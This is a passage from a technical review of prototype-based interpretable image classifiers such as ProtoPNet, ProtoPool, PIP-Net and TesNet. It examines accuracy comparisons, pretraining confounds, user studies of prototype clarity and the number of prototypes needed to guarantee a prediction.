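| | PIP-Net | 515 | 88.2% | | −4.2 |

The ResNet-152 black box comes from Chen and colleagues. Their ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 reached 79.2%, and none of their ProtoPNets trailed its corresponding black box by more than 3.5 points, so their ResNet-34 black box can't have exceeded 82.7%. The other baselines come from Janusz and colleagues.

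TesNet beats ProtoPool in all three groups that contain both, by 2.4 and 1.3 points on CUB and by 3.3 points on Cars. These gaps are much larger than the standard errors over five runs, which are at most 0.3 points. In a more recent pair of results with a DenseNet-161 backbone, the 2,000-prototype model in *Diverse by Design* also beats ProtoPool on CUB, by 81.6% to 80.3%.

ProtoPShare's loss of accuracy depends partly on who runs it. With a DenseNet-161 backbone, *Diverse by Design* lists ProtoPShare at 74.4%, whereas ProtoPShare's developers reported 76.5%.

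### Pretraining on iNaturalist

Rymarczyk and colleagues write that ProtoPool has the highest accuracy on CUB, above even models with many more prototypes, such as TesNet. This claim relies on ProtoPool's 85.5% accuracy with the iNaturalist backbone, but their comparison doesn't include TesNet with that backbone.

Pretraining on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet probably accounts for four to five points of ProtoPool's accuracy with ResNet-50. When pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPool reaches 80.3% with ResNet-34 and 81.5% with ResNet-152, and ResNet-50 is between these two in depth. If TesNet gained as much from iNaturalist, it would still be more accurate than ProtoPool.

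The same problem affects the claim that an ensemble of three ProtoPools (87.5%, 606 prototypes) beats one of five TesNets (86.2%, 10,000 prototypes). The ProtoPool ensemble almost certainly uses the iNaturalist backbone, because otherwise combining three of the weaker models would have raised accuracy by 6 points, far more than any ensemble in the earlier sections gained.

PIP-Net's 82.0% on CUB also depends on this pretraining. Nauta and colleagues say in their supplement that they used iNaturalist weights for CUB, as ProtoTree did. ProtoTree's weights were for a ResNet-50, so the ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net presumably started from ImageNet weights, and the table lists it that way.

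Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool (85.5%) and PIP-Net (82.0%) under "ResNet-50", alongside a black-box model and a ProtoQuant model that were both pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoQuant's 82.5% looks only slightly better than PIP-Net's result, but PIP-Net's pretraining was better suited to birds.

The same table contains a larger error. It gives ProtoPool 91.6% on Cars, which is the accuracy of five ProtoPools with 975 prototypes in total. That figure puts ProtoPool 2.6 points above the black box and 3.4 above ProtoQuant, but a single ProtoPool with ResNet-50 reaches 88.9%, which is 0.1 points below the black box and 0.7 above ProtoQuant.

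### Which black box

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 78.7% accuracy on CUB in *This Looks Better than That*, which uses uncropped photographs, 84.5% in the ProtoQuant paper and 86.6% in the QPM paper. ProtoPool's 85.5% could therefore be 6.8 points above the ResNet-50, 1.0 above it or 1.1 below it, depending on which figure is used.

The lowest baseline was probably not pretrained on iNaturalist, although the prototype models next to it were. Replacing ResNet-34 with the ResNet-50 in that table raises accuracy by 8.7 points for ProtoPNet and 9.6 for a variant called Deformable ProtoPNet, but by only 2.7 for the black box. A black box also pretrained on iNaturalist would probably have improved more.

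The accuracy lost to interpretability also varies with the backbone. On CUB, ProtoQuant loses 2.0 points with ResNet-50, 0.8 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and nothing with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. The differences can be much larger on ImageNet, where InfoDisent, another model that leaves its backbone frozen, loses 13 points with ResNet-50 but only 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large. A single pair of accuracies is therefore weak evidence about a method in general.

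### Cosine similarity and tuning

A different similarity score or more careful tuning can also improve accuracy without changing the number of prototypes. *This Looks Better than That* examined this with ProtoPNeXt, a framework that combines the parts of several prototype models in one codebase.

The experiment compared Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If a patch vector points in the same direction as a prototype of length 1 but is twice as long, their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. But their Euclidean distance is 1, so ProtoPNet's score is only 0.69, compared with 9.2 for identical vectors.

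An automatic search chose settings such as the learning rate and the number of prototypes per class, with the same budget of 12 days of computing per backbone for each version. On all six backbones, cosine-similarity models with the search's initial settings were more accurate than the best Euclidean model after tuning. Deformable prototypes, which consist of several pieces that can shift, brought no clear further gain within this budget.

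TesNet also uses cosine similarity, while ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare, ProtoTree and ProtoPool use Euclidean distance. Some of TesNet's lead over ProtoPool may therefore come from the similarity score rather than from having ten times as many prototypes. If so, using fewer prototypes reduces accuracy by less than the 1.3 to 3.3 points in the matched comparison. Training ProtoPool with cosine similarity would test this directly.

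ProtoPNeXt offers some evidence that the price can be low. In a further search, the objective rewarded three properties of the prototypes as well as accuracy. One was a small number of distinct prototypes, measured for ordinary prototypes by

number of classes / number of distinct prototypes

A ProtoPNet with 2,000 distinct prototypes for 200 species scores 0.10. With the iNaturalist ResNet-50, this search found a model with 253 prototypes that scores 0.79 and is 86.2% accurate. That accuracy is 0.2 points lower than the 86.4% reached by the search for accuracy alone. The corresponding loss was 1.5 points with DenseNet-161 and 0.6 points with VGG19.

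The 253-prototype model is slightly more accurate than ProtoPool with the same backbone, even though its photographs were uncropped and it isn't designed to share prototypes between classes. Sharing is evidently not the only way to get close to one prototype per species. The search gives every species the same whole number of prototypes, so 253 is probably the number left after duplicates were removed. Rymarczyk and colleagues had found that ProtoPNets with few prototypes from the start lose many points of accuracy, but those models used Euclidean distance and had no comparable tuning.

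ProtoPNeXt's claim to the highest accuracy on two of the six backbones is less secure. It holds for the models with the best results on the test photographs. If one instead chooses models on a separate validation set, as one would have to in practice, ProtoPNeXt ties with Deformable ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 (86.4%) and falls 0.1 points short on DenseNet-161. (The main results table lists the DenseNet figures under VGG, apparently because the column headings are swapped.)

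Using the test set for model selection raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points for models with rigid prototypes. Many older papers in this field had no validation set, so a difference of less than a point between two of their results may be due entirely to selection on the test set.

### A common retest

Schlinge and colleagues avoided most of these mismatches by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net themselves under the same conditions. All three models used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into four parts. They trained each model four times, using a different part for validation each time, and ran 50 tuning trials per dataset.

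Besides CUB and Cars, the experiments used two datasets that are less common in this field. NICO has photographs of ten kinds of animals, which were split so that the test backgrounds differ from the training backgrounds. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and the models had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of a single class.

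| Model | CUB | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 40.6% |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 46.3% |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 62.4% |

On AwA2, a prediction probably counts as correct only if all attributes are right, which would explain the low accuracies. All the models reach 92% to 94% on the F1 score, which gives credit for individual attributes.

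In the retest, PIP-Net is the most accurate model on every dataset. It leads ProtoPool by 6.7 points on CUB and 2.5 on Cars, whereas in the original papers ProtoPool led by 3.5 and 2.4 points with matching backbones. The reversal on Cars can't be due to iNaturalist, since neither paper used it for Cars.

Schlinge and colleagues expected their training recipe to lower performance, and said they aimed to test whether the models remain interpretable under suboptimal training. They halved the length of the prototype vectors in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool from 256 to 128 numbers, varied the colour and brightness of the training photographs, and set the initial weights between ProtoPNet's prototypes and other classes to 0. The results therefore reflect how well each method tolerates a new recipe more than how accurate it can be. ProtoPool needs a carefully chosen temperature schedule, so its performance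 may drop more than PIP-Net's.

Some of the explanations for the lower accuracies are doubtful. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's 8-point drop on CUB mainly to using a coarser grid than the original's 28 by 28 patches. But the grid was equally coarse on Cars, where accuracy fell only 0.7 points (from 86.5% to 85.8%). Pretraining explains this pattern better, since the original PIP-Net used iNaturalist pretraining for birds but not for cars.

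The retest paper also describes ProtoPool as 5 to 10% below its original accuracy on both datasets. The drop on Cars, from 88.9% to 83.3%, is in this range, but the drop on CUB, from 85.5% to 67.3%, is 18 points. iNaturalist pretraining might explain four or five of those points. The retest didn't include a black-box model, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the training recipe.

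### Why PIP-Net's local size is 12 or 68

The retest also gives very different explanation sizes from the original papers. Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net with ResNet-50 uses 12 prototypes to explain a prediction on CUB, counted for all classes. Schlinge and colleagues report 68 for the same backbone and dataset. They changed the model's grid and also counted differently:

| | PIP-Net paper | Retest |
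|---|---|---|
| Patches per photograph | 784 | 49 |
| Minimum score for a prototype to count | 0.1 | One tenth of the highest score in the photograph |
| Prototypes with zero weight for every class | Left out | Apparently included |
| Local size on CUB | 12 | 68 |

A coarser grid could increase or decrease the number of prototypes found in an image. Each cell is larger and more likely to contain several parts, so its probability may be split among several prototypes that each pass the threshold. But there are also fewer cells in which a prototype can be found.

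The relative threshold can only increase PIP-Net's count. PIP-Net's scores never exceed 1, so a tenth of the highest score is at most 0.1. If the best match in a photograph scores 0.6, any prototype scoring above 0.06 counts.

The treatment of unused prototypes probably matters most. The retest's formula counts every prototype above the threshold, whether or not it has a weight for any class. In the retest on CUB, only 858 of PIP-Net's 2,048 channels had a class weight, but the unused ones still respond to something in the photographs. A channel that detects sky would count towards the explanation even if it can't affect any class score.

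The other datasets support this reading. The table gives the average local sizes in the retest:

| Model | CUB | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,348 | 1,198 | 16 | 184 |
| ProtoPool | 168 | 170 | 3 | 88 |
| PIP-Net | 68 | 69 | 71 | 70 |

PIP-Net's local size hardly changes across datasets, although the number of prototypes with a class weight falls from 858 on CUB to 514 on Cars and 206 on AwA2. A count of relevant prototypes should normally fall too, whereas the numbers of channels and patches are the same for all four datasets.

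If the active prototypes were a random sample of all 2,048 channels, about 28 of the 68 active prototypes on CUB would have a class weight, along with about 17 of 69 on Cars and 7 of 70 on AwA2. These are rough estimates, because channels with a class weight may be active more or less often than the others.

The tanh loss, which penalises prototypes missing from a batch of 64 training photographs, gives another way to check. If every prototype appeared about once per batch, a photograph would contain on average one 64th of them. Dividing the global sizes in the original paper by 64 comes close to the published local sizes:

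| PIP-Net model | Global size | Global size / 64 | Published local size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 731 | 11.4 | 12 |
| CUB, ConvNeXt | 495 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 669 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt | 515 | 8.0 | 9 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 346 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Pets, ConvNeXt | 172 | 2.7 | 4 |

By the same calculation, counting all 2,048 channels would give about 32 for the original ResNet-50 models, even with the original grid and threshold. Unused channels could therefore explain the increase from 12 to about 32, and the grid, the threshold and other differences in training would explain the rest. The calculation also suggests that PIP-Net's short explanations depend partly on the batch size, and that larger batches might shorten them further.

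Counting unused channels puts only PIP-Net at a disadvantage, because almost every prototype in the other two models belongs to at least one class. PIP-Net still has the smallest local size on CUB and Cars, and its real lead is probably larger than measured. On NICO, the retest gives a local size of 71 for PIP-Net and 3 for ProtoPool, but most of those 71 prototypes may not influence any prediction, because NICO has only ten classes.

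## Whether fewer prototypes are also clearer prototypes

A model with 200 prototypes is easier to inspect than one with 2,000 only if people can tell what each prototype stands for. In published measurements, how clear the prototypes are depends more on the training method and the backbone than on the number of prototypes. But few experiments have varied only the number of prototypes, and most user studies compare models that differ in several ways.

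### The sun or the dog

Nauta and colleagues illustrate the risk of having too few prototypes with a set of clip-art pictures. Pictures with a sun or a dog belong to one class, and the rest belong to the other. A person would expect two prototypes, one for the sun and one for the dog. But training could map suns and dogs to the same place in feature space, so that a single prototype responds to both.

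The model with the mixed prototype can classify every picture correctly and is half the size. A prototype of the sun alone would miss pictures that contain only a dog, so a tight limit on the number of prototypes favors mixing. ProtoPNet's losses don't prevent mixing, because suns and dogs belong to the same class. After projection, the prototype shows one training patch. If that patch shows a sun, the explanation for a picture of a dog is that the dog looks like the sun.

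### How purity is measured

Nauta and colleagues used the body parts marked in CUB to find out how often real prototypes mix different parts. For each prototype, they took the ten photographs that match it best and cut a 32-by-32-pixel patch from each. Purity is the share of these patches that contain the centre of the same body part. If seven patches contain the beak and three contain a wing, the purity is 0.7.

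The table gives the average purity on the training photographs. On the test photographs, the scores differ by at most 0.02.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.92 |

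Purity is an imperfect measure of clarity. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for tree leaves or for "anything bright blue" scores low even though people understand it. Purity also doesn't account for colour, so a prototype that matches both red and black crowns can still score 1.

The sun-or-dog problem can't be the main cause of ProtoTree's low score, because a prototype that mixed five body parts equally would score higher, at 0.2. Most of ProtoTree's patches probably show background or a spot on the bird between the marked points, so they contain no marked centre.

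### Size or training

Among the four older models, purity falls as the number of prototypes falls, which Nauta and colleagues consider consistent with the sun-or-dog problem. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because ProtoPShare's merging retrains only the classification layer, so a surviving prototype has the same ten best patches as before. Merging can therefore change average purity only through which prototypes it removes. Purity also can't be used to detect a bad merge, since a beak prototype that replaced a belly prototype would keep the same purity.

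That leaves ProtoPool and ProtoTree as evidence. They have the same number of prototypes, but their scores differ by 0.22, more than twice the gap between ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Prototype count therefore can't be the only cause of the differences in score.

PIP-Net doesn't fit the pattern. Its ResNet version has about a third as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but they are clearly purer. A likely reason is its alignment loss, which trains the model to assign two altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype. PIP-Net's prototypes are also much purer with a ConvNeXt backbone than with a ResNet. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt benefits from dividing the image into patches in its first layer, whereas the last layers of a ResNet locate features poorly. They also suspect that the ResNet's 2,048 channels are a disadvantage, which would mean that having more prototypes can make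 them less pure.

Nauta and colleagues also measured purity after PIP-Net's first training stage, before the model had learned any classes. It was 0.29 with ResNet and 0.61 with ConvNeXt, so the ConvNeXt version was already purer than any of the older models. The second stage raised purity to 0.63 and 0.92 and reduced the number of prototypes in use.

Some of this rise may come from discarding unclear prototypes, which raises the average even if the others stay the same. Suppose the early ResNet score is an average over all 2,048 channels and the 731 surviving prototypes did not change. To explain the rise, the discarded channels would need an average purity of about 0.10, which is plausible for channels that respond to sky or leaves. Under the same assumptions, the discarded ConvNeXt channels would need an average of 0.05. But the early ConvNeXt scores would then have a standard deviation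 of about 0.44, higher than the measured 0.38, so some of the surviving prototypes probably improved as well.

An experiment with OPAL also suggests that training is the main factor. Carretero and colleagues measured consistency, which is high if a prototype keeps matching the same body part in test photographs of its class. When they removed two of OPAL's training mechanisms, accuracy stayed the same but consistency fell markedly. OPAL fixes the number of prototypes before training, so a change in that number is unlikely to explain the drop.

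Sharing prototypes may still cause problems. Schlinge and colleagues found in their retest that the regions highlighted by ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped with the background more than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net. They argue that backgrounds are easy to share because the same background occurs with many classes. However, ProtoPool trained poorly on CUB in this retest, so a better-trained version might rely less on the background.

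### Splitting prototypes

*Personalized Interpretability* comes closest to changing only the number of prototypes, because its method, YoursProtoP, splits inconsistent PIP-Net prototypes in two. On CUB, splitting the ten prototypes that an automatic check ranked most inconsistent raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. In a model with 495 prototypes and an average purity of 0.92, this would raise the average by only about 0.001.

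In a user study with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, participants first judged which of the selected prototypes were inconsistent. They then sorted the patches of those prototypes, and the method split the prototypes accordingly.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before splitting | Judged more consistent after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% |

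People considered almost all of the selected bird prototypes inconsistent even though their purity was already 0.84, possibly because people notice differences in colour, which purity does not measure. The ratings after the split may be somewhat generous because the participants were judging their own sorting.

Splitting prototypes can also reduce accuracy. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds assembled from 26 known parts, accuracy fell as the number of split prototypes grew, but the split prototypes became purer, mostly in the first few splits.

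Some small models have fairly clear prototypes without any splitting. The model in *Tell me why* (2025) uses 77 prototypes for Oxford-IIIT Pet, about two per breed. For each prototype, its user study examined 50 random samples where the prototype had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of the samples fitted the prototype's most common category, such as "breast", and for 17 prototypes all of them did. Nauta and colleagues report a purity of 92% for PIP-Net's similarly compact model on PartImageNet, but they define purity differently, as the share of detected patches that overlap with the same object part.

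### Two studies by the developers

The developers of ProtoPShare and ProtoPool also ran user studies, but neither tested whether a smaller set of prototypes is clearer.

For ProtoPShare, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time and asked which pair was more consistent. One pair had the most similar activations, the criterion ProtoPShare uses to choose which prototypes to merge, and the other was the closest in feature space. Each person answered five questions. Of the 285 answers, 195 (68%) favoured the pair with similar activations, 61 favoured the other pair, and 29 were undecided. The result supports ProtoPShare's way of choosing pairs, but the study did not compare a merged model with the original.

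To evaluate ProtoPool, Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 40 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate how salient highlighted features were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each worker answered 60 questions. The average rating was 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for a version of ProtoPool that used ProtoPNet's similarity score instead of focal similarity. ProtoPool and ProtoTree have about the same number of prototypes, so prototype count can't explain the difference between their ratings.

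A prototype can also be rated salient without having a single meaning, because each question showed only one photograph, with and without the highlight. A prototype that highlights the sun in one picture and a dog in the next could get the top rating both times.

### Comparing six models with people

Davoodi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, also on Mechanical Turk. They trained six part-prototype classifiers with a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, Stanford Cars and ImageNet photographs of seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They also included ACE, a method that extracts visual concepts from images without building a classifier. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and further check questions filtered out careless answers.

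In one experiment, participants saw prototypes from two models and could accept either, both or neither as a relevant part of the animal or car. Another experiment showed each prototype next to the region it had matched in a new photograph and asked whether the two were conceptually similar. In the last one, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the model had predicted. The table gives the results for the four models discussed in earlier sections:

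| Model | Prototype acceptable | Similar to the matched region | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The number of prototypes does not determine how acceptable they are. TesNet and ProtoPNet both have ten prototypes per class, but their results differ by 30 percentage points. ProtoTree, which is designed to need far fewer prototypes, comes second.

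ProtoTree scored 89.6% in the first experiment despite its purity of 0.13, probably because participants saw each prototype only in its own training photograph, whereas purity depends on ten photographs. A prototype can show a clear wing in one photograph and match something else in others. In the second experiment, which showed such matches, ProtoTree scored only 35.0%.

The two models with more prototypes did better on similarity, but no model reached 45%. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found few clear prototypes when they asked 15 people about ten ImageNet classes. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were fully useful for identifying the class.

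ProtoPool's low result in the guessing experiment, 48.8%, is worse than it looks, because participants saw only photographs for which the model's ten most active prototypes led to the same decision as all of them. Davoodi and colleagues had first tested each model this way. On CUB, ProtoPool reached the same decision in 12% of cases with ten prototypes, and in only 39% with 100 of its 202.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ProtoPool's decisions depend on many prototypes and each prototype belongs to several classes. Sharing makes the whole model smaller, but here it made individual predictions harder to follow.

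However, the task probably exaggerates the difference. The explanations listed each prototype's classes as anonymous numbers. For ProtoPNet, a participant could choose the number that appeared most often without looking at the pictures. This shortcut is less reliable for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each came with three class numbers. ProtoPNet's 96.0% is therefore weak evidence that people understood its prototypes.

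### One prototype per class

None of the studies by Rymarczyk, Sinhamahapatra, Davoodi and their colleagues systematically varied the number of prototypes within one model. YoursProtoP added prototypes, but only by splitting those it had identified as inconsistent. The experiment in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* varied explanation size, but it used named concepts rather than prototypes.

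While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues observed that a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group in the ImageNet set, reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. They give no figure for the similarity and did not test this model with participants.

They argue that a classifier only has to tell classes apart. If a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.2 to the fox prototype and 0.1 to the other six, the model classifies it correctly, even though it resembles none of the prototypes. With one prototype per class, the fox prototype also has to respond both to photographs that show only the face and to those that show only the back and tail, much like the prototype for sun and dog. This suggests that accuracy can stay high even with too few prototypes for a convincing explanation.

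### More examples, closer matches

Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, varied the number of prototypes in a model whose prototypes are whole images, drawn at random from the training set, instead of parts. To classify a new image, the model repeatedly compares it with these stored examples and adjusts its internal description of the image. It then shows the user the three examples with the highest activation.

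The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. LPIPS and DISTS are automatic estimates of how different two images look to people, so lower is better. The last column measures how much information the examples shown share with the new image, so higher is better.

| Stored examples | Accuracy | LPIPS | DISTS | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.63% | 0.575 | 0.339 | 0.106 |
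| 500 | 96.63% | 0.559 | 0.330 | 0.117 |
| 2,000 | 96.69% | 0.540 | 0.322 | 0.121 |
| 5,000 | 96.69% | 0.534 | 0.318 | 0.128 |

As the number of examples grew, accuracy hardly changed, but the examples matched the new image better. Choosing the number by accuracy alone would lead to 200 examples, which gave the poorest matches. The matches improved modestly, by about 7% on LPIPS and 6% on DISTS, mostly before 2,000 examples.

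This is also what we would expect from random sampling. A model with 5,000 examples has about 500 per class to choose from, compared with about 20 for a model with 200, so it is more likely to have one that looks like the new photograph. Part-prototype classifiers learn their prototypes instead of sampling them at random, so they might match well with fewer. Kim and Ha did not test whether people notice the improvement, and they acknowledge that automatic measures are an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

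A close match also doesn't show what an example stands for. If a stored picture contains both a sun and a dog, the user can't tell which of them mattered. But the larger collection means more to look through only for someone who wants to inspect the whole model, because a single explanation shows three examples whether the model stores 200 or 5,000.

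## How many prototypes are needed to guarantee a prediction

Two photographs can share the same explanation and still get different classes if the explanation omits prototypes that affect the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) measures how many prototypes an explanation must list to rule this out. For a ProtoPNet on CUB with 2,000 prototypes, only ten per species, the average is about 240.

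They illustrate the problem with a toy model for emperor and royal penguins:

| | Emperor beak | Neck patch | Black back | Royal beak | Yellow crests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Activation, first image | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Activation, second image | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first image scores 115 for the royal penguin and 47 for the emperor. If the explanation lists only the most active prototype, it amounts to "this is a royal penguin because it has a royal beak". In the second image, the royal beak has the same activation and is again the most active prototype, but the emperor scores higher, 137 to 115.

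An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of statements about an image's activations or patch similarities such that every image satisfying them gets the same class. "Latent" means the statements are about the network's internal description of the image, not its pixels. In the penguin model, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction. If the explanation also lists the neck patch, with an activation of 3, and includes the statement that no other prototype has a higher activation, the royal penguin wins by at least 14 points. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but listing it limits how active the remaining prototypes can be.

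### The top-k bound

The simplest method lists prototypes from most to least active, regardless of class, until the list guarantees the prediction. Each unlisted prototype must have an activation between 0 and that of the weakest listed one. To test a list, the method takes each rival class in turn, assigns the unlisted prototypes the activations in this range that most favour that class, and checks whether the predicted class still scores higher.

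Suppose a model has ten prototypes per class, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others. The predicted class's activations are 5.0, 4.8, 4.6 and so on down to 3.2, and they are the ten highest in the model. If only the top five are listed, they guarantee the predicted class a score of only 23, because its other five activations could be zero. A rival class's ten prototypes could each reach 4.2, the lowest listed activation, for a total of 42.

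| Prototypes listed | Predicted class, at least | Rival class, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.0 | 42 |
| 6 | 27.0 | 40 |
| 7 | 30.8 | 38 |
| 8 | 34.4 | 36 |
| 9 | 37.8 | 34 |

Guaranteeing the prediction therefore requires nine of the ten prototypes. ProtoPNet's initial weights of −0.5 between prototypes and other classes would not change this, because they widen the gap between any two classes' scores by the same factor.

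If each class has three prototypes and the predicted class's activations are 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, the top two don't guarantee the prediction, because they total 9.8 and another class could still reach 14.4. All three do, because they total 14.4 and another class could reach at most 13.8. Limiting each class to three prototypes therefore shortens the list from nine to three, but the list then includes every prototype the class has.

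Real lists are much longer because the predicted class's prototypes are rarely the most active ones in the model. In this set-up, a rival class can score up to ten times the weakest listed activation, so the prediction is guaranteed only once that activation is no higher than the average of the predicted class's own ten. The list must therefore include every prototype more active than this average. If a sparrow's ten prototypes average an activation of 2.5, and 300 prototypes of other species exceed 2.5 because many birds have similar eyes and bellies, the list has more than 300 entries.

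### Using the distances between prototypes

The top-k bound doesn't account for where the prototypes lie in feature space. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it can't also be close to another that is far from the first. Suppose a patch is 0.1 away from prototype A, and prototypes A and B are 2 apart. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 1.9 and 2.1 away from B. With ProtoPNet's similarity score, its similarity to B is then between 0.20 and 0.24, whereas the top-k bound allows any value up to 4.6.

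Distances to several prototypes further narrow down where the patch can be. Each distance places the patch on a sphere around a prototype, and two such spheres intersect in a smaller sphere. If the patch is at a distance of 1 from both of two prototypes that are 1.6 apart, it must be exactly 0.6 from the point halfway between them. Each further prototype can shrink the region. Soria and colleagues apply the same idea to angles for models that use cosine similarity. For PIP-Net, they use the fact that a patch's probabilities sum to 1, so a patch with a probability of 0.9 for one prototype has at most 0.1 left for any other.

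However, each distance concerns only one patch, and B could still match one of the other 48. These explanations therefore list pairs of patches and prototypes, and can become very long. On CIFAR-10, where the model has a single patch per image, Soria and colleagues needed an average of 6.6 pairs to guarantee a correct prediction with the triangle inequality, compared with 36.9 prototypes for top-k. On CUB, with 49 patches, they needed 671 pairs, compared with 217 prototypes for top-k. For incorrect predictions on CUB, the explanation had to include all 98,000 pairs.

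To make the two methods' counts comparable, the paper multiplies each top-k list by the number of patches, because a prototype's activation limits its similarity to every patch. Top-k then has a size of 10,632 on CUB, and the triangle inequality looks far better. But a user reads "the highest similarity to this wing is 4.4" as one statement, so the unmultiplied count seems closer to the user's reading effort. Top-k is also much faster. In the later comparison of architectures, it took about one second per photograph for ProtoPNet on CUB, while the method based on spheres took 41 minutes.

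### Measured sizes for ProtoPNet

The table gives average top-k sizes for ProtoPNets trained with ten prototypes per class. CIFAR-100 has small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, and Flowers has photographs of 102 kinds of flowers.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Accuracy | Needed if correct | Needed if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 83% | 37 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 62% | 868 | 941 |
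| Flowers | 1,020 | 72% | 194 | 526 |
| Pets | 370 | 82% | 68 | 123 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 90% | 12 | 141 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 84% | 217 | 352 |

The Cars and CUB models have almost the same number of prototypes, but guaranteeing a prediction that is correct takes about 18 times as many on CUB. If the predicted class's ten prototypes are the most active in the model, those ten are always enough. The average on Cars is 12, which suggests that predictions there are often close to this case. On CUB, many prototypes of other species must be more active than some of the predicted species' own.

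Soria, Chihani and colleagues found something similar in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*. Their ProtoPNet for CUB was less accurate (68%), and guaranteeing a prediction took 427 prototypes on average and always more than ten. They suspect that explanations grow large when training has not clearly separated the prototypes of different classes. If so, separation would shorten guaranteed explanations, but it also makes it harder for classes to share prototypes.

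Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for the models they tested. This is too strong for Cars, where correct predictions need an average of 12 prototypes and many photographs could need ten or fewer. The method also treats the unlisted activations as independent of one another. The worst case it checks might have all ten prototypes of a rival class at the limit and the predicted class's unlisted ones at zero, and perhaps no photograph produces those activations. A list that passes the test is certain to be sufficient, but a shorter one that fails might also be sufficient for all real images, so the measured sizes are upper limits on the number of prototypes needed.

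Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones on every dataset in the table, so list length could serve as a warning sign even if nobody reads the list. This is probably partly because wrong predictions tend to have a narrow lead, which is harder to guarantee. The lead itself might be just as good a warning and is much simpler to compute.

### Whether smaller or sparser models need fewer

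In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues compared five designs, including a ProtoPNet variant whose prototypes are Gaussian probability densities. They could not train ProtoPool successfully on Flowers or Pets. The table shows average top-k sizes, with the share of all prototypes in brackets.

| Model | Flowers | Pets | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (19.5%) | 99 (26.6%) | 314 (15.7%) |
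| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 (25.2%) | 63 (17.1%) | 95 (4.7%) |
| TesNet | 295 (28.9%) | 16 (4.4%) | 58 (2.9%) |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (30.5%) |
| PIP-Net | 135 (17.6%) | 131 (17.0%) | 18 (2.3%) |

Another method, tried on PIP-Net, uses the model's sparse weights. It first lists every prototype with a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score. Since presence scores can't exceed 1, each rival class's score has an upper limit even if none of its prototypes are listed. In the toy model from the PIP-Net section, the black face and the red wing give the cardinal 7.5 points. The gray catbird's only weight is 4, for the leaf, so it can't score more than 4, and listing the cardinal's two prototypes is enough to guarantee the prediction.

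This method reduced PIP-Net's lists to 103 prototypes on Flowers and 30 on Pets. On CUB it needed about 216, far more than top-k. This may be because the method leaves every unlisted prototype at its maximum of 1 and must rule out 199 other classes, whereas each new entry in a top-k list lowers the limit for all unlisted prototypes.

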